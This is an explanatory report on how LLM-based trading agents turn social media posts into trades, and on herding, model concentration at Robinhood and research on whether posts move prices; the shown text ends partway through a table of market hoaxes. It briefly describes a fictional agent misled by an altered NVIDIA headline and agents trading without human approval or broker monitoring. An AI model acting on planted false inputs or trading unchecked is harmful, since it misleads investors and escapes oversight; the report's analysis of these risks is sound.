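# AI research agents, social media signals and herding in financial markets

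## How does a social media post become an AI agent's trade?

An AI research agent is a computer system that gathers information on an investment and then gives an opinion on it, recommends a trade or places an order. It is built around a large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which is trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language. Programs have placed orders on stock markets for decades, but most worked from numbers such as prices and trading volumes. An LLM agent can also work from a newspaper article, a company's annual report or a rumour on Reddit.

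LLM systems that carry research through to a trade began to appear around 2022, according to *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary investors now have them too. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own agents to its trading platform, and in September it announced agents built into its app for people with no technical knowledge (Robinhood, 2026).

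*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), a report on that announcement, describes a hypothetical case in which agents confer and then buy or sell an asset together, which could make prices swing more or even start a panic. Agents could also sell together without conferring. The steps an agent takes between finding a post and sending an order help explain how.

### From the post to the order

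In this invented example, Tarn is a listed maker of kitchen appliances. One evening a Reddit user writes that a third Tarn kettle in their building has caught fire and that the local shop has stopped selling them. By morning the post has a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 399.

Before any model reads the post, software has to find it. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system modelled on the staff of a trading firm, with a separate LLM agent in each job. The system's sentiment analyst has tools for searching the web, Reddit and X. A search can return far more than the model will read, so the software ranks the results and passes on the first few. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "top-k" posts, where k is the number the designer allows. If the kettle post ranks below k, it has no effect on the trade, even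 if it is true.

Data collection can also fail without stopping the analysis. In the log that Xiao and colleagues printed from their system for Apple on 19 November 2024, the Reddit search found no significant posts for the whole week, even though Apple is one of the largest companies in the world. The system's social media analyst noted that this might mean a gap in the data, but still wrote its report from ready-made daily sentiment scores, such as 0.5445 for 15 November and −0.201 for 12 November.

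Next the LLM reads what it has received. Often it turns the text into a sentiment signal, a score of how favourable a body of text is to an asset. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and some 620,000 Reddit posts and comments about GameStop, AMC and Nokia. They cut each entry to its first 400 characters, and the model returned four numbers for it:

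- sentiment, the emotional tone, from −1 to 1
- bullishness, whether the writer leans towards buying or selling, also from −1 to 1
- sarcasm, from 0 to 1
- relevance to the stock, from 0 to 1

A post's tone can be the opposite of its view on a stock. A user who writes furiously about short sellers (traders who bet that a price will fall) and vows never to sell is negative in tone but bullish on the stock.

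The scores for single posts then have to become one signal for the day, and here the arithmetic matters a good deal. Suppose the model gives the kettle post a sentiment of −0.8 and a bullishness of −0.6. Nine other posts about Tarn that day are mildly cheerful, with 0.2 on both measures and a Reddit score of 9 each. All ten have a relevance of 0.9 and a sarcasm of 0.1. Kilian and Kleffmann used three formulas, and they give three different answers:

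- The plain average of bullishness is +0.12, which is mildly favourable.
- An average that weights each post by its Reddit score plus one is −0.45, because the kettle post now counts 40 times as much as any other.
- A composite index adds sentiment to bullishness, multiplies the sum by relevance and by one minus sarcasm, and weights the result by the logarithm of one plus the Reddit score. The logarithm shrinks the kettle post's advantage to about 2.6 times, and the index comes out at −0.01, or neutral.

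The same ten posts and the same model can lead to buying, selling or doing nothing, depending on a formula that somebody chose beforehand. The result is not necessarily a useful forecast. Kilian and Kleffmann found that the relation between their signals and returns varied by stock.

Other agents write a paragraph instead of a score, and many do both. The social media reading is usually one input among several. In a pattern described by Sua and colleagues, separate agents analyse social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator merges their findings into a stance on the stock. TradingAgents and several other published systems fit this pattern. In TradingAgents, two agents first argue for and against buying over several rounds, and a facilitator picks the side that prevailed. In Tarn's case, the social media agent might report the warning about fires while the news agent finds nothing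 and the accounts agent reports healthy profits, so the system may well choose to hold.

An agent can also trade on a view days after forming it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional agent that picks up an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 more on Day 5. Someone who checked only the Day 5 news would find no reason for the second purchase.

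Before an order goes out, a controller checks it against limits, such as those on position size, borrowing and the loss at which to close the position, and can change or block it. The controller may be ordinary code or another LLM. In TradingAgents, three agents with different risk tolerances discuss the trade and a "fund manager" agent approves it. Retail tools have a simpler version. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it.

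### Informing, recommending and trading

Some agents only provide information, and the person who asked for it decides whether to trade and places any order. For example, one sample request in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is for the agent to look at news, social sentiment and recent prices and build a case for and against a stock.

An agent that recommends trades prepares a specific trade and waits for a person to accept it. The agents inside Robinhood's app work this way by default, but customers can turn approvals off.

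A trading agent acts on a standing instruction. Robinhood gives the example of buying $100 of a stock whenever its price falls 2 percent or more in a day. Customers who connect an outside agent can tell it to skip confirmation, and Robinhood warns in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not supervise, monitor or audit such agents. The company also plans "Loops", which would run a strategy every morning or all night, but its product page still listed them as coming soon on 31 October 2026.

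The degree of autonomy matters because people add delay and disagreement. If a hundred people read the same warning about Tarn at the same time, they will act at different hours and some will not act at all, whereas a hundred agents with permission to trade could all act in the same second. Requiring customers to approve trades helps only to the extent that they look at what they are approving, and tapping yes to every alert is close to full automation.

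### What the orders do to the price

Suppose 100 agents each decide to sell 100 Tarn shares when the price is $50.00. Buyers have standing orders for 1,000 shares at $50.00, 1,000 at $49.90, 1,000 at $49.80, and so on in ten-cent steps. These orders supply the stock's liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price far.

If all 100 orders arrive together, 10,000 shares are sold to the waiting buyers at once. The first 1,000 sell for $50.00 and the last 1,000 for $49.10. The average is $49.55, so the sellers receive $4,500 less in total than they would have at $50.00. The highest remaining offer to buy is now $49.00, and this 2 percent drop from $50.00 is the orders' price impact.

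If the agents instead spread the same orders over an hour, one every 36 seconds, they sell about 167 shares a minute. If new buyers keep adding orders for 200 shares a minute at $50.00, the queue at that price never runs out and every share sells for $50.00. Order flow is purchases minus sales over a period, counting only the traders who want to deal immediately. Over the hour it is minus 10,000 shares in both cases, and only the timing of the orders differs.

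This flatters the slow case somewhat. Real buyers who see sale after sale start to suspect bad news, and they lower their bids.

Whether the sudden fall was a mistake depends on whether the kettles are dangerous. A share's fundamental value is its worth based on the cash it will pay its owner. If the post is false and a Tarn share is still worth $50, the fall is an error, and anyone who notices can buy at about $49 and help push the price back up. But if the kettles are dangerous and a share is now worth $49, the burst of selling corrected the price almost instantly. The error was then in the slow version, where buyers overpaid by $1 on each of 10,000 shares. Agents that sell in unison on true news can therefore make prices more accurate. Outside laboratory and simulated markets, nobody knows the fundamental value exactly, so the two cases are hard to tell apart while they are happening.

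### Herding, correlated response and feedback trading

A regulator who examined Tarn's trading record would see 100 sales of the same size, close together, and a lower price. At least three explanations would fit that record.

Herding means setting aside one's own information to do what others do. Suppose each agent has read the post and the accounts and concluded that it should hold Tarn. Each then checks a list of the day's most-sold stocks, sees that a few early sales have put Tarn near the top, and sells after all. The remedy is to hide or delay information about other traders, or to make each agent commit to a view before it sees the list. Giving the agents different models may achieve little if they all follow the crowd.

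Another is correlated response, which means acting alike because of the same input or model, without copying anyone. Here the 100 agents run on one model, search Reddit at 9:30, find the kettle post and reach the same conclusion. No agent has any information about the others, so hiding the list of most-sold stocks would change nothing. Using different models and sources would help, and so would checking whether the post is true. If it is true, the only remaining problem may be that the agents all trade at 9:30.

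The record also fits feedback trading, which is buying because the price rose or selling because it fell. This time no agent has read the post. A pension fund sells a large block of Tarn for reasons of its own, the price drops 2 percent, and each of the 100 agents has a rule to sell after a 2 percent drop. Neither fact-checking nor a wider choice of models would help, since the rule leaves nothing to judge. More varied thresholds would. So might a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading after a large price move and gives buyers time to come back. (Robinhood's sample instruction runs the other way. It buys after a fall, and a crowd of agents following it would cushion the drop.)

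Reacting to news and reacting to prices overlap in practice. An agent that sells after reading the headline "Tarn shares slide" is reacting to a price move reported as news. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that much web news about listed companies appears after a price move and describes it. The study tested whether an LLM's judgments of news items track the market's reaction to the underlying event or just follow the price. The judgments correlated with unusual returns around the announcement, even in the period after the model's release, when it could not have learned the outcome in training. The correlation was weak, with a weekly rank correlation of 0.119, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is some evidence that an agent can read the event itself, but it does not rule out that the agent is largely following the price.

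A better way to separate these explanations is to rerun the decision without the post, the list of most-sold stocks, or the price drop, removing one at a time, and see whether the agent still sells. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer of a trading agent needs. One is replay on identical inputs, which the studies they reviewed recorded least often of the ten. A single rerun is not enough, because LLM agents do not reliably repeat a decision even when nothing has changed.

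### Where agents become alike

The most obvious thing two investors' agents can share is the model. In the demonstration Roberts described, a Robinhood customer chose among two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and one from Anthropic, Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of 2026, which probably leads more customers to choose it. Researchers can measure how many investors use each model and how often different models agree about the same text. When a vendor updates a model it hosts, every agent built on that model can change at about the same time.

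Prompts, the written instructions given to a model, can also become similar, for instance when customers copy a broker's examples. Kilian and Kleffmann used one fixed prompt for every Reddit entry. That is good practice in a study, but a broker that did the same for all its customers would in effect give them all the same analysis.

Robinhood's agents also start with the same market data sources, and customers can add paid ones. For $8 a month, Robinhood will offer a service that tracks emerging narratives in social media chatter across thousands of US stocks. If two customers subscribed, their agents would receive data on the same viral stocks, even with different models and prompts.

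A shared model, prompt or feed leads to correlated response. A shared risk rule leads to feedback trading, and can do so even among agents that agree about nothing else. If enough people tell their agents to sell after a 5 percent loss, their reasons for owning the stock no longer matter. Shared timing has little effect by itself, but if a thousand agents that already agree all check the market at the opening bell, the result can be the burst of selling in the Tarn example.

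Agents can herd only if they have some way to see what others do or think, and social media partly provides one. Besides its information about kettles, the kettle post has a score of 399 points, which carries information about the crowd. An agent that weights posts by their score takes in some of the crowd's opinion without looking at a trade.

Agents' trades can also differ for many reasons. Customers own different stocks, set different limits and approve trades at different times of day. Some designers deliberately build in disagreement. *CSTrader* (2026), a test system for trading virtual items from a video game, includes an agent that uses Reddit sentiment as a contrarian signal, treating strong optimism as a possible sign of an overheated market.

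## How many investors use these agents, and on how few models?

Far more investors ask a chatbot about a stock than let an agent trade for them. The two groups should be counted separately, since people who only ask still decide for themselves whether and when to trade.

### People who ask a chatbot

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors by the financial website Investing.com. Of these, 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions, and 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions. Nearly a quarter named market herding as a concern.

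"AI tools for investment decisions" could cover both someone who asked Claude to explain a price-earnings ratio and someone who bought whatever Gemini suggested. People who answer a financial website's survey may also follow markets more closely than the average shareholder, so we can't assume the 62 percent holds for everyone who owns shares. We also can't tell from the answers whether anyone traded differently as a result.

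### Accounts in which an agent trades

The firmest numbers come from Robinhood. According to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026), it had some 27 million funded customers when it opened to outside agents on 27 May 2026, and agents could trade only stocks at launch. Customers who want an agent to trade have to open a separate "agentic" account, and the agent can spend only the money they move into it. In June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents at brokers.

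The Information reported in July that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early that month. By then, Robinhood had also begun letting agents trade options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and a small sum spent on options can control a much larger amount of stock.

Robinhood said that more than 150,000 of its 29 million customers had agentic accounts by 29 September. The number had doubled in under three months but was still only about one in 190 customers.

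Many of these accounts may do little trading. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers seemed to use them mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's results with their own or setting several agents against each other.

Robinhood also announced in September that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" on the platform, but an agent also uses a tool when it looks up a price or checks a balance. Across 150,000 accounts, the total averages about 200 uses per account per day, which is plausible for lookups but hard to believe for trades.

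The figure of 150,000 accounts dates from before Robinhood put agents inside its own app, where they need no technical setup, so the total could rise quickly. The figure also leaves out eToro, Public and Coinbase, which, as Roberts noted, let customers connect agents too.

### How much money the agents control

Agentic accounts held more than $250 million in late October 2026, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's earnings call. Customers held close to $400 billion on the whole platform, so agents controlled about one dollar in every 1,600. If there were still about 150,000 agentic accounts, the average balance was about $1,700, or less if the number had grown, compared with roughly $14,000 for the average Robinhood customer. Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages a portfolio for a fee, already had $1.6 billion from 285,000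 customers in April.

Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, said on the call that use of the agents was accelerating. A chief executive has an incentive to stress growth to shareholders, but the rise in the number of accounts is consistent with his claim.

The share of daily trading that comes from agents is unknown. Robinhood's figure is for the money in the accounts, and an account can trade its whole balance several times a day or leave it untouched for months. But US stock trading runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a day, and if every agentic account at Robinhood sold all its holdings on the same day, the sales would be roughly a thousandth of that day's trading, or less. Together, the accounts are so small that they could hardly move the market as a whole.

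A single small stock would be easier to move. In the Tarn example, 100 agents sold shares worth about $500,000 and pushed the price down 2 percent. At $1,700 an account, about 300 accounts with all their money in Tarn would have the same effect. That many accounts, one in every 500 of Robinhood's agentic accounts, seems possible for a stock that is popular with these investors and that few others trade.

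Some simulations assume a much larger role for agents. Kohli replays past crashes with agents holding 10 percent of the market, which in the US would mean trillions of dollars. Today's accounts are far smaller, so results like these describe a possible future.

The trading firms that handle Robinhood's orders may be among the first to notice a change. Robinhood charges no commission on stocks and earns money by selling its customers' orders to these firms. As The Information explained, the firms benefit most when customers' trades are unlikely to signal a broader market move. If agents trade on news faster than people do, their orders could become less profitable to handle and the firms might pay less for them. Agents with predictable strategies could have the opposite effect. In July it was probably too early for the firms to tell.

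### Funds and banks

Professional use is harder to count, since a fund doesn't have to open a special account to consult an LLM. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) names RockAlpha and Composer as LLM agents that already manage real money. It also cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, in which 72 percent of US banks lacked either a way to shut off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. The question covered AI models in general, and a bank could give the same answer about a customer-service chatbot, so the result is little help in estimating how many banks use LLMs for trading.

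Business spending gives some idea of which models professionals use. Three providers received 88 percent of business spending on LLMs in 2025, according to figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Kohli cites. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a stake in how providers rank. Its figures also cover businesses of every kind, and hedge funds may choose different models.

### How concentrated the models are

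If most investors' agents run on one company's models, a mistake in those models reaches most investors. The usual measure of this concentration is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each provider's market share.

Statcounter (2026), a web analytics company, published these shares for AI chatbots in March 2026: ChatGPT 78.16 percent, Gemini 8.65, Perplexity 7.07, Microsoft Copilot 3.19, Claude 2.91 and DeepSeek 0.02. Written as fractions and squared, they give:

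0.611 + 0.007 + 0.005 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.000 = 0.625

ChatGPT contributes nearly all of the index's value. The index would be 1 if one provider had the whole market, and close to 0 if the market were split among a great many tiny providers. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same provider, which here is five in eight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same concentration, here 1.6.

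By September 2026 ChatGPT's share was 80.5 percent on Statcounter's measure, and Kohli puts the index at 0.66. Other measures differ considerably. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's summary of estimates by the analytics company Similarweb, reports that in October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini 24.7 percent and Claude 11.7 percent. Those shares give an index of about 0.40.

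| Measure | Source | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal-sized providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to websites, September 2026 | Kohli, from Statcounter | 80.5% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Web visits to chatbots, October 2026 | Momentic, from Similarweb | 56.6% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Business spending on LLMs, 2025 | Kohli, from Menlo Ventures | 88% for the top three together | 0.28 | 3.6 |

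Kohli describes the 80.5 percent as a share of chatbot usage, but Statcounter counts only referrals, which are visits to a website by people who clicked a link in a chatbot (*ChatGPT falls to all-time low*, 2026). Its sample covers more than 3.8 billion page views a month across over 1.5 million websites, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT reigns sovereign in the AI chatbot market share*. But someone who asks ChatGPT whether to sell Tarn and reads the answer without clicking a link isn't counted. The measure also overstates the popularity of chatbots that show more links.

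Similarweb's estimates are more relevant to people who ask for advice, though they count web visits and leave out phone apps. ChatGPT's lead seems even smaller on phones. Fortune (2026), citing data from the research firm Apptopia, reported that ChatGPT's share among chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent in 2026. So 0.66 is probably too high for ordinary chatbot users, and calculations that start from it, including some of Kohli's, probably overstate how concentrated investors are.

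A bigger problem is that none of these measures separates investors from other users. They also largely miss the agents that matter most here, which send requests straight to a model without anyone opening a chatbot. Those requests aren't counted in web visits or app use. Business spending figures include some of them, but combine them with everything else companies do with LLMs.

If customers using agents inside Robinhood's app can choose only between OpenAI and Anthropic, as in the demonstration that Roberts saw, the index cannot fall below 0.5, its value when each company has half the users. If the free OpenAI model raised OpenAI's share of users to 90%, the index would be 0.82, higher than any figure in the table. Robinhood's announcement gave no breakdown by model. It mentioned "several leading AI labs", so customers may have more options than the demonstration showed.

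Investors may act differently from one another even when the index is high. Two OpenAI customers may use different models, or ask the same model different questions about different portfolios. Investors may also act alike when the index is low, because models from rival companies can reach the same conclusion. The effective number of independent investors is the number of fully independent decision-makers whose errors would average out as well as the actual group's do. It depends on how much the models agree as well as on market shares.

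### Shared data and shared designs

Robinhood's in-app agents all start with the same dozens of market data sources. Customers can also subscribe to data services from 11 companies. Most cost $5 to $10 a month, and the first month of each is free. This benefits customers, because a professional data service can cost far more than a small investor would pay. It could also lead thousands of agents to start using the same few services at about the same time. Robinhood has not said how many people subscribe to each.

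Nasdaq, which runs the US stock exchange of the same name, sells one of these services for $10 a month. It offers a near real-time view of investors' sentiment and positions, based on trading in stocks and options. This gives an agent the information it needs to herd, but whether it would follow the crowd or bet against it depends on the model and its instructions.

People who build their own agents can also start from the same design. Wang and Saxena write that builders copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, and that the most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is only a bookmark, and many people star a project without ever running it. Wang and Saxena also checked the seven designs in their review that came with code, and none included code for sending orders to a market. Anyone who wants to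 trade with one has to add that code, which must deter many of the people who starred it.

Builders who do go ahead may keep more of the published design than they realise. They can easily replace the model but may leave the prompts, the list of news sources and the number of posts per search unchanged. Two agents with different models could then still read the same ten posts about Tarn.

Posts from Reddit, X and StockTwits (a social network for investors) can reach an agent in two ways. The agent can search a platform, as the social media analyst in TradingAgents does with Reddit and X. Or a company can collect posts and sell a summary, as with Narravance's $8 service on viral stocks for Robinhood customers. Robinhood's announcement does not list the platforms that service uses. Agents that run their own searches may find different posts, because they search at different times and with different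 words. But if a false post gets through Narravance's filter, every subscriber's agent could receive it.

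## Do social media posts move prices?

Social media posts can move prices, and a false one can do it within minutes. On ordinary days the effects are much smaller, and many posts are reactions to prices that have already moved.

As in the Tarn example, a fall should last if the post is true and reverse if it is false, and researchers use this difference as a test. They score the tone of many texts and check whether the first price move reverses over the following days or weeks. A lasting move suggests that the texts carried information, while a reversal suggests price pressure, which is buying or selling that pushes a price away from fundamental value.

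The test only works on averages. A single price can recover because of unrelated good news, or stay low for months because nobody corrects a false story.

Some social media posts are themselves news. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions a Truth Social post by the US president that sent the market into a frenzy in October 2025. Investors had good reason to react, because a president can change policy.

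### Pessimism in a newspaper column

Tetlock ran a well-known version of the test in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, using "Abreast of the Market" columns from 1984 to 1999. This daily Wall Street Journal column covered the previous day's trading. A program counted how many words in each column fell into each of 77 categories. A statistical procedure then combined the counts into one score, which mostly tracked pessimistic words.

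When pessimism in the column was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones Industrial Average returned 8.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less the next day, or about $8 on a $10,000 investment. The index recovered 6.8 basis points over the following four trading days, and the remaining 1.3 was too small to distinguish from zero. Tetlock concluded that pessimism went with temporary selling pressure, because new information about companies should have caused a lasting loss, and there should have been no loss if investors had ignored the column or already knew everything in it. To allow for investors who were slow to read the column, he also left out price changes before 10 a.m. the next day, and most of the effect remained.

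This doesn't prove that the column made anyone sell, since it may have reflected pessimism that investors already felt. Prices also affected the column. After a 1 percent fall in the Dow, the next column's pessimism rose by 5.8 percent of a standard deviation. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that a 1 percent fall would add enough pessimism to lower the next day's return by roughly half a basis point, or 0.005 percent, so the feedback between prices and the column would die out almost immediately.

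The effect was larger and lasted longer for small companies than for large ones. Individuals own more of the shares in small companies, and Tarn would probably be a small company.

### Message boards and Twitter

In *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, Antweiler and Frank (2001) collected 1,559,621 messages about 45 large companies, posted on Yahoo! Finance and Raging Bull in 2000. They labelled 1,000 messages by hand as buy, hold or sell, and trained software to label the rest. They found that busy message boards predicted more trading and larger price swings, even after accounting for articles in the Wall Street Journal. The link was strongest for small trades, which suggests that the boards reflected day traders' views.

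The messages were poor at predicting whether a price would rise or fall. People were more bullish about internet companies than about older ones throughout the year, while the internet companies' index lost more than 40 percent and the Dow about 5 percent. In the published version, Antweiler and Frank (2004) did find a statistically significant but economically small effect on returns. In a separate study, *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns*, Antweiler and Frank (2002) examined more than 35 million Yahoo! Finance messages and found that the most discussed stocks later had unusually poor returns.

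Antweiler and Frank chose large companies, which left out the stocks that are easiest to manipulate. They describe a 15-year-old who bought a small stock, then posted the same message about it on as many as 200 Yahoo boards before leaving for school.

Twitter gave researchers far more text to study, and some made much bolder claims. In 2011 Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng analyzed almost 10 million tweets from 2008 and reported that the calmness of tweets predicted with 86.7 percent accuracy whether the Dow would rise or fall. A hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, started trading on the idea and closed in under a year.

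Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, bought the tweets that still existed from the same period and used the same search terms, but could not reproduce Bollen and colleagues' result. They used standard tools because they did not have the original team's private scoring software, which might in principle have detected something theirs missed. But Bollen and colleagues had left out their tweets from 2007 and early 2008 without explanation. When Lachanski and Pav added tweets from before the original period, they found no significant relation between mood and the market.

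The original result could easily have been luck. The team ran 49 tests, pairing seven measures of mood with seven models each. With the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three of these would look significant even if mood had no effect. The 86.7 percent accuracy figure came from only 15 trading days in December 2008, so it represents 13 correct predictions. A designer of a trading agent who tries dozens of prompts and scoring formulas on old data will probably also find one that seems to work by chance.

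Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence in *Market Signals from Social Media*. They used millions of posts from StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha (a site for investors' articles) from 2013 to 2021 to measure sentiment (how bullish the posts were) and attention (how many there were). They removed the part of each signal that company news could explain, then built a daily index of each for the whole market.

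Days of high sentiment tended to follow about five days of rising prices. Over the next 20 days, prices lost nearly all of that gain. Days of high attention tended to follow falling prices, and the market fell further the next day and did not rebound. So an agent that counts posts and an agent that scores their tone could reach different conclusions on the same day, and each conclusion could be partly justified.

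Cookson and colleagues also looked at days when the market moved by at least 2 percent. After a sharp fall, sentiment dropped and attention rose, and both changes lasted for days. After a sharp rise, neither changed much. Posts therefore seem more likely to add to a fall than to a rally, at least across the whole market. Sentiment showed no sign of changing before the large moves, so the moves probably caused the posts.

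In an interview for the University of Colorado Boulder's *Market mood swings*, Cookson argued that sentiment spread across many companies must be emotion rather than information. This seems too strong, because a rise in interest rates, for example, is information about nearly every company at once. The reversal over 20 days is better evidence of emotion.

Other studies mostly agree that tone has a short-lived effect. Lachana and Schröder found that the sentiment of market articles on Seeking Alpha was related to short-term returns but caused no permanent change in prices. In *More than Words* (2023), Adams, Ajello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that overnight Twitter sentiment helped predict the next day's stock returns. In *The price impact of tweets*, Yang, Fernandez-Perez and Indriawan found that, within the trading day, the same increase in buying moved prices more when tweets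 were more numerous and more positive. This may be because sellers hold back when they see widespread enthusiasm. If so, a group of agents would move prices most in the most talked-about stocks.

### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

Many members of the Reddit forum WallStreetBets favor very risky trades, but some write long "due diligence" reports on companies. In *Place your bets?*, Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2021) studied how share prices moved after these reports. The average two-day return for buy recommendations was 1.1 percent. Prices then rose another 2 percent over the next month and nearly 5 percent over the next quarter. This suggests that the reports contained useful information, because prices should have fallen back if enthusiasm alone had pushed them up.

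The published version, *Place Your Bets?*, finds that the reports predicted returns and news about companies' cash flows only until the GameStop episode of January 2021. Afterwards, many more reports were about stocks that were attracting attention or whose prices buyers might be able to push up, and these reports accounted for most of the decline in quality. An agent that had learned to rely on the forum from its earlier record would have kept relying on it after the reports stopped predicting returns and cash-flow news.

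Even the earlier result is in some doubt. In *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?*, Wildi tested both the forum's overall mood and its due diligence reports and found little or no signal about future prices, except for "meme stocks" such as GameStop and AMC, which owed much of their popularity to social media.

WallStreetBets members seem to influence one another. In *From Micro to Macro*, Semenova used two statistical methods designed to separate this influence from people reacting to the same events. Users' views of a stock depended partly on what their peers had written and partly on the stock's recent returns. Small investors also bought more of a stock after members discussed it. Some of this may be herding, but people can be persuaded by a good argument without setting aside their own information.

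### What posts did and did not cause in GameStop

GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, is the usual example of Reddit moving a stock. Its shares rose about 2,700 percent from a low on 8 January 2021 to a peak of $483 on 28 January, according to *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania* (Harty, 2021). By the end of the first week of February they had fallen more than 86 percent from that peak, but were still at about four times the January low.

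Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, investigated GameStop and listed five things that came together in the stock: large price moves, large changes in trading volume, heavy short selling, frequent mentions on Reddit and heavy coverage in the mainstream media (SEC, 2021). The number of accounts trading the stock rose from 10,000 to almost 900,000 in a few weeks. Many of those people may have heard about GameStop on television, or noticed it because the price was already soaring. Ryan Cohen, a well-known entrepreneur, had also joined the company's board in January, which was real news about the business.

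The staff considered whether a short squeeze explained the rise in GameStop's price. In a short squeeze, a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares to close their bets, which raises the price further. This was plausible because short sellers had bet against roughly as many shares as GameStop had issued. The staff found that short sellers' purchases probably raised the price at times but were a small part of all buying. They concluded that positive sentiment kept the price rising for weeks.

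In a gamma squeeze, investors buy call options, which give the right to buy shares. The dealers who sell the options protect themselves by buying the shares, which pushes the price up. The staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze, partly because most of the growth in options trading was in puts, which give the right to sell.

Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and five colleagues dispute both findings in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *An Academic Critique of the SEC's GameStop Report* (2022). The SEC staff inferred short positions from trading records that began on 24 December 2020, so they missed positions opened earlier, and they counted purchases only by the accounts with the larger short positions. Mitts and colleagues also point out that puts can have the same effect as calls. A dealer who sells a put hedges by shorting the stock, and has to buy some of those shares back as the price rises.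 They estimate that a large volume of GameStop trading came from this kind of hedging, but without the SEC's private data they could not say how much it moved the price.

It's reasonable to say that enthusiasm on social media helped drive GameStop's 2,700 percent rise, but it's unclear how much of the rise it explains. The SEC staff could not determine why people bought. They also left open whether anyone had manipulated social media to stoke the enthusiasm, according to *US SEC praises equity market structure, absolves short sellers in GameStop report*.

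The fall is ambiguous too. It fits the pattern of price pressure that reverses, but several brokers, including Robinhood, restricted purchases of GameStop at the end of January. SEC staff attributed the restrictions largely to collateral demands from clearinghouses, which guarantee trades. With many buyers shut out, the price might have dropped even if the mood on Reddit had stayed the same.

### Can an LLM predict returns from text?

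Older sentiment programs mostly counted words or learned from labelled examples. An LLM can judge that a chief executive selling her own shares may be a bad sign, even if a headline about the sale contains no negative word. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested this in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, using news headlines (not social media posts) about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines all came after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

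A portfolio sorted by GPT-4's answers moved in the direction they implied on about 90 percent of days when the news came out. Traders could not have profited from this initial move, because prices reacted before they could act on the headlines. But prices tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two, especially after bad news and for small companies. A portfolio rebuilt each day to buy stocks with good overnight headlines and short those with bad ones earned an average of 34 basis points a day before trading costs.

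Suppose every purchase and sale costs 0.1 percent and the trader replaces the whole portfolio each day. They pay twice on the stocks they own and twice on the stocks they short, for a total of 0.4 percent, which is more than the 0.34 percent they earn. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit.

The drift depended on the kind of news. Prices reacted almost fully and at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results. They reacted too slowly to executives' trades in their own company's shares and to presentations at specialist conferences. If more investors used LLMs, prices should reflect news of these trades and presentations sooner and become more accurate.

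Lopez-Lira and Tang found some evidence that this is happening. They use the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate by how much the return varies. Cookson and colleagues put the long-run ratio for the US stock market at 0.3 to 0.5. The GPT-4 strategy had these annualised ratios:

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
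| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call the decline "suggestive" evidence that growing use of LLMs is making prices more efficient. The timing only partly supports this, because the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first and last figures also cover only a few months each. An annualised Sharpe ratio based on five months of data can easily be off by 1.5 in either direction, so even the drop from 2023 to 2024 could be chance. The advantage probably shrinks as more people trade on the same reading of the news, as it does for most strategies that become popular, but these figures can't show how much of the decline comes from LLMs.

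### Hoaxes and viral posts

One false report can move prices within minutes, an effect that is hard to see in studies of average days. These six episodes are among the best-known examples.

| Episode | Price move | Time taken | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Emulex press release, 25 August 2000 | Emulex fell about 59% | 16 minutes | Most of the loss, the same day |
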